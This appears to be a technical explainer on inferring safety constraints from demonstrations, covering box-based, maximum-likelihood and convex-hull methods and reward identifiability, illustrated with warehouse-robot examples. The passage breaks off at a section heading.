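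The alternative is to use the doubtful routes but give them less weight. In a test with people steering a car in a driving simulator, the program treated routes with less than 90% of the cost of the driver's route as definite violations. Between 90% and 100%, the assumed probability of a violation fell steadily to zero. The resulting map was less accurate than in any of the team's other experiments, which is unsurprising when some labels are wrong.

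In their 2020 paper, Chou and colleagues require only that the demonstrator's route be *locally* optimal, meaning that no small permitted change would improve it. An operator who always passes the slippery patch on the left, and has never noticed that the right is shorter, meets this standard. The learner can still infer that wherever the objective alone would favour a shorter line, some constraint must be preventing it. A bend in the route therefore shows that there is a boundary at the bend.

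Assuming only that the demonstrations are locally optimal prevents the learner from forbidding the right-hand side merely because the operator overlooked it, but it also lets the learner prove less. Chou and colleagues show that perfect demonstrators always reveal at least as much of a forbidden region as locally optimal ones, provided that the learner can examine every better route. In one of their examples, two routes bend around a box. If the learner assumes that these are the best routes possible, it can prove that part of the box is forbidden. It can't prove this if it assumes only local optimality, since an obstacle as thin as a line would explain both bends. If the demonstrations aren't even locally optimal, the guarantees no longer hold, although they report that in practice their estimates still tended to err on the cautious side.

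### The most probable rule

Scobee and Sastry build the imperfection into their model of the demonstrator. Following an approach called maximum entropy, they assume that a person chooses each possible route with a probability that grows with its reward:

P(route) = exp(β · reward of the route) / Z

Here Z is the sum of exp(β · reward) over all possible routes, so that the probabilities add up to 1. The number β measures how reliably the demonstrator chooses high-reward routes. At β = 0 all routes are equally likely, and as β grows the demonstrator becomes more likely to take the best one. A prohibition removes some routes from the sum, which makes Z smaller and, as with the size principle, makes every remaining route more probable. The best explanation is the rule that removes the most probability without removing any route a demonstrator took.

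Suppose there are ten equally good routes through the warehouse. A candidate rule forbids four of them, and five recorded trips all use the other six. Without the rule, each trip had a probability of 1/10, and with it 1/6. The logarithm of the likelihood, which is the probability of all the recorded trips together, rises by

5 · ln(10/6) = 2.55

so the data are about 13 times as probable under the rule. Knowledge of the goal changes this figure. If the four avoided routes were better than the rest by one unit of reward (with β = 1), the gain would be 5.17, because it would be stranger that nobody used them. If they were worse by three units, it would be only 0.16. Nobody would have taken them anyway.

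Each candidate prohibition in this method forbids a single state, action or feature. The algorithm starts with no prohibitions and repeatedly adds the one that deletes the most probability, given those already chosen. Choosing one at a time does not always produce the best combination, but after two additions the algorithm has deleted at least 75% as much probability as the best pair would have, and the figure never falls below about 63%, however many it adds. Because all three kinds of rule are scored on the same scale, the learner can tell whether "never enter this cell" explains the behaviour better than "never turn left".

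The original method is exact only when the outcome of every action is certain. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations* (McPherson, Stocking and Sastry, 2021) extends it to machines that sometimes slip. The rules can permit a small chance of entering a dangerous state, and the learner sets the limit on that chance as low as the demonstrations allow. If the riskiest move any operator made had a 5% chance of sliding onto the patch, the learner infers a limit of 5%, unless the floor layout makes a higher risk unavoidable.

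### Why likelihood alone forbids too much

Deleting a route that nobody used can only make Z smaller, so it never lowers the likelihood. Suppose the five trips in the example used only three of the ten routes. A rule that forbids the other seven raises the log-likelihood by 5 · ln(10/3) = 6.02, compared with 2.55 for the original candidate. In an unrestricted class, the most probable rule is therefore always "do only what the demonstrators did". Scobee and Sastry point this out and list some remedies. A designer can restrict the class to a library of plausible rules, or subtract a penalty for each additional prohibition. They themselves add simple prohibitions one at a time and stop early.

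They stop adding prohibitions when the next one would bring the predicted behaviour only slightly closer to the observed behaviour, as measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. In this setting, the reduction in divergence equals the gain in log-likelihood per demonstration. A rule that excludes a share p of the behaviour the learner currently expects reduces the divergence by −ln(1 − p). A threshold of 0.1, which corresponds to p = 9.5%, worked well in their tests. At that threshold, the learner adds a prohibition only if it would otherwise expect demonstrators to break it on at least about one trip in ten.

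The threshold does not depend on the amount of data. In the example, the improvement is 0.51 whether the log contains one trip or twenty. But if no rule existed, a single trip would miss the four routes 60% of the time, five trips would do so 8% of the time, and twenty trips would almost never do so. A learner with a short log can easily mistake chance for a prohibition. Scobee and Sastry's simulations show this effect. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a very low threshold, the predictions matched the data closely, but many of the inferred prohibitions were false.

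The threshold is still needed with more data, because there is always something that nobody happened to do. McPherson and colleagues gave their program 100 simulated demonstrations and let it keep adding rules. The first few rules greatly increased the likelihood, and the fifth was also correct. The sixth wrongly forbade a harmless item at the edge of the area the demonstrators had used, while real prohibitions further out remained undiscovered.

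A test with people produced both kinds of error. Scobee and Sastry used recordings of 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle on a floor divided into one-foot-wide cells. The method requires a known reward, and a practical way to obtain it was to use earlier recordings of people crossing the same floor when it was empty. The learner found the obstacle in the middle, but it also forbade three free cells. It missed some of the obstacle's cells because the cells it had already forbidden made visits to them unlikely. A lower threshold would have added the missing cells, at the risk of more false ones.

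### Which way the errors fall

A learner that prefers few prohibitions errs towards permitting too much. In Scobee and Sastry's grid simulation, one real prohibition banned diagonal moves up and to the left. The goal lay to the right, so hardly anyone would have made such a move, and the learner never found the rule even with 100 demonstrations. The omission is harmless when predicting those demonstrators, but not when sending a robot to a shelf on the upper left. A single careless operator can also make the learner miss a prohibition, because the method never forbids anything that occurs in the log. After one trip across the slippery patch, it permits every cell on that trip.

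A robot may also permit too much if its list of forbidden places contains only those that Chou and colleagues' method proves forbidden. Under their assumptions, everything on the list is forbidden, but the list may cover little more than a thin ring. The cautious learner described earlier instead tends to forbid too much.

Inferred violations can also lead a learner to forbid too much, if it spreads the blame across many states. Zhang and colleagues train a network to give each better-scoring alternative a high *average* cost, so that all of its states are suspected of breaking the rule. In their tasks this was mostly fair, as at least 75% of those states did break it. But when trained on the alternatives alone, the network rejected every state in a mixed test set, although the true rule permitted between 26% and 77% of them. Adding terms for the demonstrators' own behaviour corrected most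 of this, but the learned rule still permitted less than the true one in all five tasks.

The 2020 method of Chou and colleagues can label any state "safe", "unsafe" or "unsure", depending on whether all the remaining rules agree. If the demonstrations are locally optimal and the class contains the true rule, a robot that stays in "safe" states will never break that rule, though it may find no route to its goal. A robot that avoids only the "unsafe" states may break the rule in an "unsure" one. The designer can also request new demonstrations to reduce the uncertainty. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) describes a method that chooses their starts and goals so that the demonstrator's route will resolve as much of it as possible. In the 5 by 5 example, no choice of start and goal would settle the last two cells, so someone would have to inspect them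 directly.

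## What happens when the class is too small or too large?

A learner that knows the form of a rule can judge cases that nobody has recorded. Suppose the warehouse robot also has an upper speed limit for empty aisles. The log records speed once a second and includes every speed up to 1.8 metres per second, in steps of 0.1. The learner has also inferred that 2.1 breaks the limit, because a run identical to a recorded one except for briefly reaching 2.1 would have arrived sooner. The hypothesis class determines what the learner can conclude about other speeds.

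| Class | Certainly permitted | Certainly forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| One threshold: nothing above some speed | Everything up to 1.8 | Everything from 2.1 up |
| One forbidden band of speeds | Everything up to 1.8 | Only 2.1 |
| Any union of intervals | Only the speeds in the log | Only 2.1 |

With a threshold, only speeds between 1.8 and 2.1 metres per second remain undecided. The learner forbids 3 metres per second, even though nobody has tried that speed, because any limit that forbids 2.1 also forbids 3. The widest class includes the true limit, but it also includes a rule that forbids only 2.1.

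Now suppose that there is no upper limit. Loads sway dangerously between 2.0 and 2.4 metres per second and travel safely above that, so the true rule is a band, and operators sometimes accelerate through it between two recordings. What the threshold learner makes of this depends on which evidence it happens to get:

- With the inferred violation at 2.1 and no faster driving, it forbids everything from 2.1 up. It is wrong about 2.8, but one threshold fits the data as well as ever.
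- If an operator has also driven at 2.8, no threshold fits, and the learner can report a contradiction.
- If the log contains 2.8 but the learner has inferred no violation, it permits everything up to 2.8, including the whole dangerous band.

A contradiction appears only when a permitted speed is higher than a speed known to break the rule. Otherwise the learner's error goes undetected, and in the last case it causes loads to fall.

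### Answering only when every remaining rule agrees

Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2019), in *Learning Parametric Constraints in High Dimensions from Demonstrations*, turned this kind of extrapolation into a method. Their 2018 algorithm classified each cell of a grid separately, and they called the grid its largest shortcoming. With ten steps per feature, a grid over six features has a million cells, while a box over the same features is defined by twelve numbers.

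The 2019 method still starts from permitted demonstrations and from routes that score better on the task's objective and so must break the rule somewhere. It no longer needs the machine's equations of motion, since a simulator can generate the higher-scoring routes. The designer supplies the form of the rule, and the program searches for parameters that put every demonstrated state outside the forbidden region and at least one state of every higher-scoring route inside it.

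For a rectangular obstacle from x₁ to x₂ and from y₁ to y₂, a permitted position (x, y) must lie to the left of the rectangle, to the right, below or above. The program gives each possibility a switch, b₁ to b₄, that is either 0 or 1, and requires

x < x₁ + M(1 − b₁)

x > x₂ − M(1 − b₂)

y < y₁ + M(1 − b₃)

y > y₂ − M(1 − b₄)

b₁ + b₂ + b₃ + b₄ ≥ 1

M is a number so large that an inequality holds for any rectangle when its switch is 0, and applies as written only when the switch is 1. The last line ensures that at least one of the four inequalities applies. The program handles cheaper routes similarly, with one switch per state. Setting a switch to 1 forces that state inside the rectangle, and each route must have at least one switch set to 1. The problem is called mixed-integer because the rectangle's limits can take any value while the switches are whole numbers. If imperfect demonstrations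 leave no solution, the program can instead find the rectangle that explains as many of the cheaper routes as possible.

Many rectangles may satisfy these conditions, and the method does not pick one. Like the grid method, it classes a position as certainly forbidden only if every remaining rule forbids it, and as certainly permitted only if every remaining rule permits it. All other positions are "unsure". A continuous space has too many positions to test one by one, so the program can also take a position whose status is certain and find the smallest cube around it that reaches an unsure one. Everything in any smaller cube then has the same certain status. If the obstacles are boxes, the certainly forbidden region is an overlap of boxes and therefore also a box, so the program can find its sides by searching outwards from one point inside it.

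If the learner can answer "unsure", it can mark two unvisited strips as unsure instead of guessing which one is the obstacle. It can be certain that the floor outside every remaining rectangle is permitted, and no rule in the class needs to have the shape of that region.

El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, studied learners that are given independent positive and negative examples and may decline to answer but must never be wrong. They proved that no such learner can answer more often than one that answers exactly when all the rules still consistent with the examples agree. If two of those rules disagree about a point, either could be true, so any answer risks an error.

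A learner that answers only when it is certain can need a lot of data in a large class. For a finite class of N rules and m examples, El-Yaniv and Wiener guarantee that the share of unanswered cases is at most a constant times (N + ln(1/δ))/m, where δ is the acceptable chance that the bound fails. The data needed can therefore grow in proportion to N, whereas in Natarajan's bound for a learner that tolerates some errors, it grows with the logarithm of N. For some classes and distributions, no learner that avoids all errors can do substantially better.

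Infinite classes differ widely in how often they leave a learner unsure. Suppose the speed learner is told the right answer after each prediction. A new speed can fall in the gap only if it is the highest permitted or the lowest forbidden speed so far, and the probability of that is at most 2/t for the t-th independent example. Over a thousand examples, that adds up to at most about 14 unsure answers on average. There is no such limit for rectangles, since a tiny one could cover any single unvisited point and nothing else.

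The *star number* of a class captures this difference. It is the largest number of points for which the class contains a starting rule and, for each point, another rule that changes the verdict on that point and none of the others. *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning* (2014) gives a star number of 2 for thresholds and infinity for rectangles and for linear rules on two or more features. According to *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (2023), the share of unsure answers is guaranteed to shrink towards zero, whatever the distribution of examples, only if the star number is finite. This is a worst-case result, and some distributions are easier than others. El-Yaniv and Wiener show that for linear rules some distributions force the learner to refuse everything, whereas on data from a mixture of bell curves the share it can answer grows towards 100%.

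### Too many boxes, or too few

All of this assumes the true rule is in the class. Chou and colleagues prove three theorems about what happens when it is and when it isn't.

If the designer has chosen the right form, every certain answer is correct. The true parameters put every demonstrated state outside the forbidden region, and every route that scores better on the task than the demonstration enters that region, so no evidence eliminates them. The true rule is therefore always among the remaining rules, and it shares any conclusion on which they all agree. This result holds for motion in discrete steps. When the program cuts continuous motion into steps, certain permissions remain correct, but the certainly forbidden region may extend past the true boundary, by at most the greatest distance between two points on the relevant stretch of a better-scoring route.

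The other two theorems concern rules made of several simple pieces, such as a forbidden region made of boxes. If the designer allows more boxes than the rule needs, the learner's certain answers stay correct, because the true rule is still in the class, with the extra boxes empty. But more rules now have to give the same answer for the learner to be certain, so it may be unsure about more states.

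If the designer allows too few boxes, the guarantee no longer holds. In the earlier example of the L-shaped patch, a learner with one box wrongly forbade four harmless cells. It makes a worse mistake about the floor outside the grid. Any single rectangle that covers the two corners the engineer named and avoids the driver's loop must lie inside the loop, so the learner concludes that the rest of the warehouse is permitted, even though nobody may have been there. If a second machine is leaking in another aisle, the robot will drive into the puddle because the learner has wrongly ruled that aisle safe. A learner with two boxes is certain only about the two named corners and the cells on the driver's route. One box could cover both corners, and the other could then lie anywhere nobody has driven.

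The theorem on too few boxes also includes the claim that every box in a solution overlaps the true forbidden region if the learner adds boxes only when the data require them. The proof is that if a box did not overlap the region, the remaining boxes would still explain the data without it. That step needs another assumption. Suppose a shortcut crosses a harmless cell that nobody has visited and then a slippery one. A single box on the harmless cell explains why nobody took the shortcut, and at least one box is needed, but this box lies entirely on safe floor. The claim holds if every state on a lower-cost route is either known to be permitted or really forbidden.

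When the designer doesn't know how many boxes to allow, Chou and colleagues start with a small number and add one at a time until the problem has a solution. This gives a lower bound on the number of boxes needed. Data alone can't give an upper bound, because part of the forbidden region may lie where it never affected a demonstration. For example, if no trip would have been shorter through the aisle with the second puddle, the log would be the same whether or not the puddle existed.

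A designer can avoid the problem with outside knowledge. If the manager is sure that the building has no more than ten rectangular hazards, using ten boxes restores the guarantee even if there are only three hazards, though the robot may be unsure about most of the floor. Without such a limit, the number of boxes approaches the true number as demonstrations cover more of the space, but the designer can't tell from the log when it has reached it.

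A follow-up, *Uncertainty-Aware Constraint Learning for Adaptive Safe Motion Planning from Demonstrations* (2020), lets the robot enter states whose safety is uncertain, as long as the estimated probability of breaking the rule stays below a chosen limit. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* represents the rule as a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over smooth functions, instead of using a fixed form, so the designer doesn't have to choose a number of boxes.

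### The experiments of 2019

Chou and colleagues first tested the box-adding method on a U-shaped region in the plane, which three boxes describe exactly. The six demonstrations came from a point that could move up to half a unit per step. After the second demonstration, two boxes were enough to explain the data, and the learner declared some permitted space forbidden. The third demonstration ruled out every pair of boxes, so the learner moved to three, and from then on its certain answers were all correct. The share of the space it could classify fell when it added the third box, so that measure alone would have made the correction look like a setback.

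The learner could not classify some of the U however many demonstrations it received, because the point moved in steps too short to expose the U's interior and the learner could not infer the rest using boxes. The 2018 grid method made no errors on the U, but it classified much less of the space, since it never extrapolates beyond the demonstrated routes. A neural network trained on the same routes misclassified some of the U's corners.

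The researchers picked these six demonstrations, like those in the later tests, for how much they would reveal. When they used 35 random pairs of start and goal instead, accuracy hardly changed but progress was slower. Many random trips never came near the U, so they revealed much of the permitted space but little of the forbidden region.

The next shape was harder for boxes. It was a letter I tilted diagonally, which no finite number of upright boxes can reproduce. With one, two, three and four demonstrations, the learner needed 3, 5, 6 and 6 boxes to fit the data. The figure levels off at six, which might suggest that six is the answer, when the true number is infinite. The guarantee of correct answers therefore never applied here. In practice the method recovered the shape well and classified far more of the space than the grid did. (The grid made some errors of its own about forbidden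 states, because its cells didn't line up with the diagonal.)

On this shape, the neural network was about as accurate as the boxes. Chou and colleagues say this is because a network has no built-in bias toward upright edges, and because the point could move freely enough in two dimensions for the program to sample plenty of more efficient routes to train the network on.

Both advantages shrink in higher dimensions. One test used a robot arm with seven joints that had to keep its hand within limits on three coordinates and three angles, as when handing someone a full cup. In the version with computed demonstrations, the hand could tilt by only 1.5 degrees about two of its axes. From seven demonstrations, the learner recovered the permitted region exactly and the forbidden region almost exactly, and nothing it marked as certain was wrong. Sampling the more efficient routes took 12.5 minutes,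 and solving for the limits took about two seconds.

In another version, a person moved the arm in virtual reality, and the program treated a route as a violation only if its cost function value was less than 90% of that of the person's route. After four of the five demonstrations, the learner still forbade some values of an angle that was unrestricted. The fifth demonstration, in which the hand turned almost to the end of its range, removed most of this error. The final limits were close to the true ones, but less accurate than those learned from computed demonstrations.

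For a simulated four-rotor drone with twelve state variables, two demonstrations were enough to recover the limits on three rates of rotation exactly. The network did worse here than on the arm, because the drone's restricted motion allowed fewer routes more efficient than the demonstrated ones. In the last test, a robot arm pushed a block around a forbidden rectangle on a table, and the program knew the block's motion only through a simulator. Two demonstrations again gave perfect accuracy, although sampling took two hours for each. The network struggled particularly with this task, because the program could not cut the routes into short pieces and the network did not learn that a violation on a long route reveals little about each state.

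The comparison with networks needs care because the results date from 2019 and the networks were tiny, with 10 to 42 units per layer. The researchers also scored the networks only on states the box learner was sure about, which excludes the unsure region, where a network also gives an answer. Most importantly, in the arm, drone and pushing tests, the true rule was a box and the learner was set up to look for one. Exact recovery from two demonstrations therefore shows the value of having the correct form, but not how a designer would find it.

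*Learning Constraints from Demonstrations with Grid and Parametric Representations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2019) treats the two methods as complementary, with a grid for rules whose structure is unknown and parameters for rules whose form is known. Results from Zhang and colleagues (2026) suggest that the gap between these two cases remains. They closely recovered a single unknown limit from one trajectory on three of four simulated machines, but their neural constraints for mazes reached an average intersection over union of 0.71. The parametric method also has a scaling problem, because each additional route adds switches and the integer program grows with the amount of data.

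### Choosing the number of corners

Operations researchers call this task inverse optimization. Given someone's decisions, they look for the problem for which those decisions were optimal. Most researchers infer the objective, but Ren, Mohajerin Esfahani and Georghiou (2025), in *Inverse Optimization via Learning Feasible Regions*, assume a known linear objective, such as total cost, and learn which decisions are permitted, using a hypothesis class of adjustable size.

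The construction starts from a simple fixed set Z, for example all lists of p non-negative numbers that add up to 1. Given an input s, such as today's prices, a decision x is permitted if

x = A(s)·z + b(s) for some z in Z

The learner fits the matrix A and the vector b, whose entries may vary linearly with the input. The list z is *latent*, meaning it never appears in the data. With this choice of Z, the permitted region is the smallest convex region containing at most p corners, and z determines how the corners are mixed. Raising p allows more corners, which widens the class. If Z is a ball instead, the permitted regions are ellipsoids.

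A region with just two corners can reproduce behaviour that an objective alone cannot. Suppose two generators must together supply one unit of power as cheaply as possible. The cheaper one supplies all of it, so production switches from one generator to the other as soon as their prices cross. A region with one corner for each generator reproduces this jump. A learner that ignores the constraint and fits a quadratic cost predicts a gradual shift instead.

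To fit the region, Ren and colleagues use two loss functions that measure how far each recorded decision is from being the best permitted one. The predictability loss is the smallest change that would make the decision optimal under the learned rule. The suboptimality loss separately penalises how far the decision lies outside the learned region and how much worse it is than the best permitted alternative. They prove that either loss is zero exactly when the decision is optimal under the learned rule. If the smallest possible average loss is above zero, no rule in the class explains all the decisions, so either the class is too small or the data are noisy. This positive loss is a graded version of the contradiction that the threshold learner could report.

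Fitting A and z together is a non-convex problem, and the algorithm is only guaranteed to reach a local optimum, so a positive loss may also mean that the search got stuck. If A may only enlarge or shrink Z, the problem becomes convex and quick to solve, but the class is much narrower. If A or z is restricted to whole numbers, a mixed-integer solver can handle the problem.

One test used five-part decisions and varied p, the number of corners. On clean data, the training loss with four corners stayed above zero for every solver, at 0.32 for the main algorithm and 0.25 for the mixed-integer one. With five or six corners, the loss was zero on both the training data and new inputs. With noise and 100 examples, the training loss fell from 0.52 at four corners to 0.14 at five and 0.13 at six. The loss on new inputs, measured against the true rule, was lowest at five corners, at 0.24 compared with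 0.31 at six. Doubling the data reduced those two losses to 0.18 and 0.19. A class that was slightly too large therefore did little harm once there was more data, but a class with one corner too few predicted poorly at both sample sizes.

The learner reached zero loss here without recovering the prohibition. The true region has ten corners, but only five could ever be the cheapest choice because none of the simulated prices was negative. A learned region with just those five corners predicts every decision in this test perfectly, but it wrongly forbids most of what the true rule permits. If a price turned negative, as electricity prices sometimes do, the best decision could lie at a corner that the learned region doesn't have.

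In a simulated power system with three plants and five regions, the learner saw prices, demands and output, but not the flows along the lines. Raising p from 3 to 6 to 9 cut the predictability loss on new data from 3.20 to 1.91 to 1.58. When Ren and colleagues trained on the suboptimality loss instead, the figures were 5.50, 1.50 and 1.61, so the last increase in p didn't help. With p at 3, both methods did worse than a fitted quadratic cost with no constraint, which scored 2.58. On a standard test network with 14 nodes, the loss was lowest with two corners, at 0.43, compared with 0.83 with one corner and 0.51 with three.

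In the last experiment, the learner knew the plants and the demands and had to find the transmission lines. Five nodes allow ten possible lines, and so 1,024 possible networks. The mixed-integer program took 23.5 seconds. The researchers estimated that an earlier method, which tries every network, would have needed about 45 minutes. The program returned a network that explained the training data with zero loss but had four lines instead of the real network's five.

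The class was large enough in this case, and the fit was perfect, but the training data did not distinguish the two networks. The program returned one of them without indicating that the other also fit. The unanimity test of Chou and colleagues would have exposed the ambiguity. It checks whether every network that fits the data includes a given line, and it would have marked at least one of the ten possible lines as uncertain.

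## What do linear costs recover when the demonstrator's goals are unknown?

To infer a prohibition from a detour, a learner must know what the demonstrator wanted, and warehouse logs rarely record that. Without it, the learner cannot tell whether an aisle is off limits or the operator merely dislikes it. If costs are linear, however, the learner can still certify some behaviour as permitted without determining why operators avoided the rest.

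### Judging a policy by its totals

The method summarises each policy by its *feature expectations*, the average discounted total of each feature over a run:

f(π) = E[ f(s₀, a₀) + γ·f(s₁, a₁) + γ²·f(s₂, a₂) + … ]

Here f lists d features, and f(π) is the vector of their expected totals under policy π. With a linear cost, the policy's expected total cost is w·f(π), where w is the vector of feature weights. A policy satisfies the prohibition if w·f(π) ≤ b. If two policies have the same feature expectations, they have the same expected total cost for every choice of w.

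Suppose the warehouse has a budget rule, x + y ≤ 8, where x is the average number of seconds per run that the robot spends within 3 metres of a person and y is the average number it spends on worn flooring. Let γ be 1. One operator's runs average (2, 6) and another's average (6, 2). The learner is not given the weights, the limit or either operator's goal.

Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, start from the fact that any mixture of permitted policies is also permitted. If the robot tosses a coin before each run and copies one operator or the other, its totals average (4, 4). More generally, if it copies the first operator with probability λ, its expected cost is

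w·[λf₁ + (1 − λ)f₂] = λ(w·f₁) + (1 − λ)(w·f₂) ≤ b

because neither term in brackets on the right exceeds b. The same argument covers every linear limit that both operators respect, so the learner does not need to know the weights. Their algorithm, CoCoRL, permits exactly the policies whose totals match some mixture of the demonstrations. These totals form the convex hull of the demonstrated points, which is a line segment for two points and a triangle for three.

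The last column of the table adds a third operator, who carries glass, takes the long way round and scores (0, 0).

| Totals (x, y) | True rule | Hull of (2, 6) and (6, 2) | Hull with (0, 0) added |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 4) | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |
| (3, 4) | Permitted | Refused | Permitted |
| (1, 7) | Permitted | Refused | Refused |
| (5, 5) | Forbidden | Refused | Refused |

With two demonstrations, the learner refuses (3, 4), although it is safer than (4, 4), because the learner has no information that less of each feature is better. With the third, the learner accepts (3, 4), because it is a mixture of the three demonstrated points with weights 9/16, 5/16 and 2/16.

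Each side of the hull becomes a linear limit in the learned rule. One side of the triangle is the true limit, x + y ≤ 8. The other two require each total to be at most three times the other. The warehouse has no such rule, and these two limits result only from who happened to be driving.

CoCoRL applies the cautious learner from the discussion of permitted examples to totals instead of states. This works because CoCoRL allows any number of linear limits, so its permitted sets are convex. Lindner and colleagues also prove that no larger set would be safe to permit without further assumptions, because for any policy outside the hull, some linear rules forbid it and still leave every demonstrator's behaviour optimal for some reward.

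Like any soft constraint, the learned rule limits averages, so a single run may still exceed the budget.

### What better demonstrators add

The hull is guaranteed to be safe as long as the operator obeyed the rule, even if the operator dawdled or took absurd routes. But the operator's skill affects whether the hull contains the best permitted way to do a new job.

If rewards are also linear in the features, some corner of the true permitted region is always among the best choices. A demonstrator who is optimal for some goal typically reveals one such corner, and demonstrators with varied goals reveal many. Lindner and colleagues assume that new jobs come from the same distribution as the demonstrators' goals, and bound the number of demonstrations needed to make the chance of missing the right corner at most δ:

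k ≥ ln(δ/N) / ln(1 − δ/N)

N is the number of corners. For ten corners and δ = 0.05, this gives about 1,060 demonstrations.

They prove a similar result for demonstrators who merely favour better policies, using the exponential model of choice described earlier. Their formula for the number of demonstrations needed is of little practical use, since it gives roughly 10¹⁸ for four features, γ = 0.9 and β = 1. The proof also assumes that a noisy demonstrator can hit a corner exactly. Where behaviour varies continuously, it is safer to conclude only that the hull gradually approaches the corners.

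If the demonstrators are optimal, the learner can also prove that some policies are forbidden. In the three-operator example, any linear reward that makes (2, 6) at least as good as (6, 2) and (0, 0) must favour more time on worn floor, unless the operator was indifferent between all three. The operator who chose (2, 6) would therefore have preferred (2, 7), so (2, 7) must break a rule. The same argument fails for (5, 5). The first operator may like worn floor and dislike people, and the second may have the opposite tastes, in which case neither would choose (5, 5) even if it were allowed. The learner refuses (5, 5) only out of caution. It still cannot tell dislike from prohibition here, but this cannot make the robot unsafe.

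The learner must estimate each demonstrator's totals from recordings, so the hull may slightly exceed the limit. By Hoeffding's inequality, with 200 demonstrators and four limits, about 1,900 independent runs per demonstrator keep the excess below 5% of the largest possible cost with 95% confidence. A stricter version keeps only the policies that lie in every hull compatible with the measurement error, but with few recordings there may be no such policies.

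### Why a shared penalty does not work

A penalty learned in one job can be too small for the next, as in the earlier example of the short route and the detour. Lindner and colleagues prove the stronger result that there may be no single penalty that explains all the demonstrators' behaviour, even when the learner knows every reward. Their counterexample is easy to adapt to the warehouse.

A robot charges at dock A or dock B, and neither dock may receive more than half of the robot's visits. The only permitted policy splits the visits evenly. In one job, both docks are equally valuable, so a penalty that makes the even split optimal must be the same for both. In another, dock B is worth one unit more, so the penalty on B must be one unit higher than the penalty on A, and no fixed penalties make the even split optimal in both jobs.

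Even within the first job, the penalty may fail to enforce the rule, because it makes the robot indifferent between the docks, and an indifferent robot may always choose A. A budget can force the robot to randomise, but ordinary reward maximisation never requires it, because there is always an optimal policy that doesn't randomise.

### Grids and junctions

Lindner and colleagues first tested CoCoRL on 10 by 10 grids with 20 goal cells, ten restricted cells, and four limits on how often the robot could visit the restricted cells. They repeated the test on 100 random grids. In one version, the goals moved after learning. In another, the robot learned on a grid where it took a random action 20% of the time, then worked on a grid without random actions.

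CoCoRL's policies were safe in all three settings and approached the best permitted reward as demonstrations accumulated. None of the three penalty-based learners was reliably safe, even though one received the demonstrators' true rewards. A simple imitator, which picked the demonstrated policy that best suited the new job, matched CoCoRL until the noise changed, because with linear rewards no point in the hull beats the best demonstration. After the change, the copied policies produced different totals and broke the limits, whereas CoCoRL looked for a new policy whose totals still lay in the hull.

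The second test used a simulated car at a four-way junction. The hidden limits were 20% of steps for speeding, 20% for driving too close to other cars, 10% for leaving the road and 5% for collisions. CoCoRL needed about 200 demonstrations to reach a high reward. After learning from left and right turns, it drove straight on safely, and it stayed safe when aggressive traffic replaced cautious traffic. The penalty learners usually avoided crashes, which lowered their reward anyway, but they sped and drove too close to other cars, and did so more often when the task changed.

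These results come from only five random seeds. Every policy the search found inside the hull was safe. When it found none, the program used a default that waited in front of the junction and earned zero reward, and this default accounts for part of the safety record.

### How much of the reward can behaviour reveal?

To separate what a demonstrator dislikes from what it is forbidden to do, we need to know how precisely behaviour reveals a reward. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study the reverse of the constraint learner's problem. Their learner knows the safety costs and limits and must recover the reward.

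Their main case is a demonstrator who maximises reward plus a bonus for randomness (entropy regularisation). Much as in Scobee and Sastry's model, this demonstrator favours better actions without ruling out worse ones. The frequency of each action therefore reflects the size of the reward differences, which a demonstrator who always took the best action would not reveal.

Without safety limits, these frequencies identify the reward up to *potential shaping*. Potential shaping assigns an arbitrary number η(s) to each state s and adds η(s) − γ·E[η(s′)] to the reward for each action, where s′ is the next state. Over a run, the additions cancel except for a term that depends only on the starting state, so behaviour does not change.

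When a safety limit binds, the observer loses even this much precision. In an example by Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, restated here for a driver, route A is worth 0 and route B is worth 2. With no limit, the driver takes B on 88% of runs. A rule caps B at 75%, so an obedient driver takes it on exactly 75%. An observer who ignores the rule infers from the 3 to 1 odds that the reward difference is ln 3, or about 1.10. An observer who knows the rule can conclude only that the difference is at least 1.10, because any stronger preference would produce the same behaviour. If the manager later lifts the cap, a robot that learned 1.10 will still take B on 75% of runs, while the driver will take it on 88%.

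A learner that knows neither the reward nor the cap can infer less from the same behavior. For example, a driver who takes B on 75% of runs may have a mild preference and no rule, or a strong preference and a rule.

In general, the rewards that fit are those obtained by taking one of them and adding any shaping and any non-negative multiple of the cost behind each binding limit. Without entropy regularisation, other rewards can fit too, since a learner can lower the reward of an action nobody takes by any amount.

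The remaining freedom in the reward matters when the machine or the floor changes. Shaping terms cancel only under the transition probabilities used to compute them, so a reward that was equivalent on a dry floor may cause different behaviour on a wet one. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that, under entropy regularisation, a learned reward is guaranteed to carry over to all slightly different dynamics and all possible limits only if it matches the true reward up to a constant. The unrestricted class, in which every state-action pair may have any reward, never meets this condition when there is more than one state.

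A narrower class can meet it. Let the columns of a matrix Φ be the reward features, and let the columns of Ξ generate all the shaping terms and safety costs. The true reward is exactly recoverable if it lies in the class and

rank [Φ, Ξ] = rank Φ + rank Ξ

The condition is that no nonzero reward in the class can be built from shaping terms and safety costs. With only routes A and B, no useful class meets it, because a constant plus a safety cost on B can produce any pair of rewards. If there is also a route C with no cap, and the designer knows that only C has an unknown reward, the class meets the condition, and the learner can recover that reward from the demonstrator's odds of choosing C over A.

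Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour tested this on a grid of 36 cells with two capped areas. The narrow class, which satisfied the rank condition, allowed rewards only on the 20 edge cells, where the true rewards were. The wide class allowed rewards on all 36 cells. The table shows how far the resulting behaviour was from the demonstrator's, from 0 (identical) to 2 (no overlap).

| Learner | Limits as in training | Limits removed |
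|---|---|---|
| Knows the limits, narrow class | 0.00000001 | 0.0000001 |
| Knows the limits, wide class | 0.000002 | 0.021 |
| Ignores the limits, narrow class | 0.095 | 0.24 |
| Ignores the limits, wide class | 0.0093 | 0.28 |

Among the learners that did not account for the limits, the wide class fitted the training behaviour ten times more closely than the narrow class because it could represent the limits as rewards, but it did slightly worse when the limits were removed. These learners were given the demonstrator's exact behaviour, so more data would not have helped.

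### When a constraint learner is a reward learner

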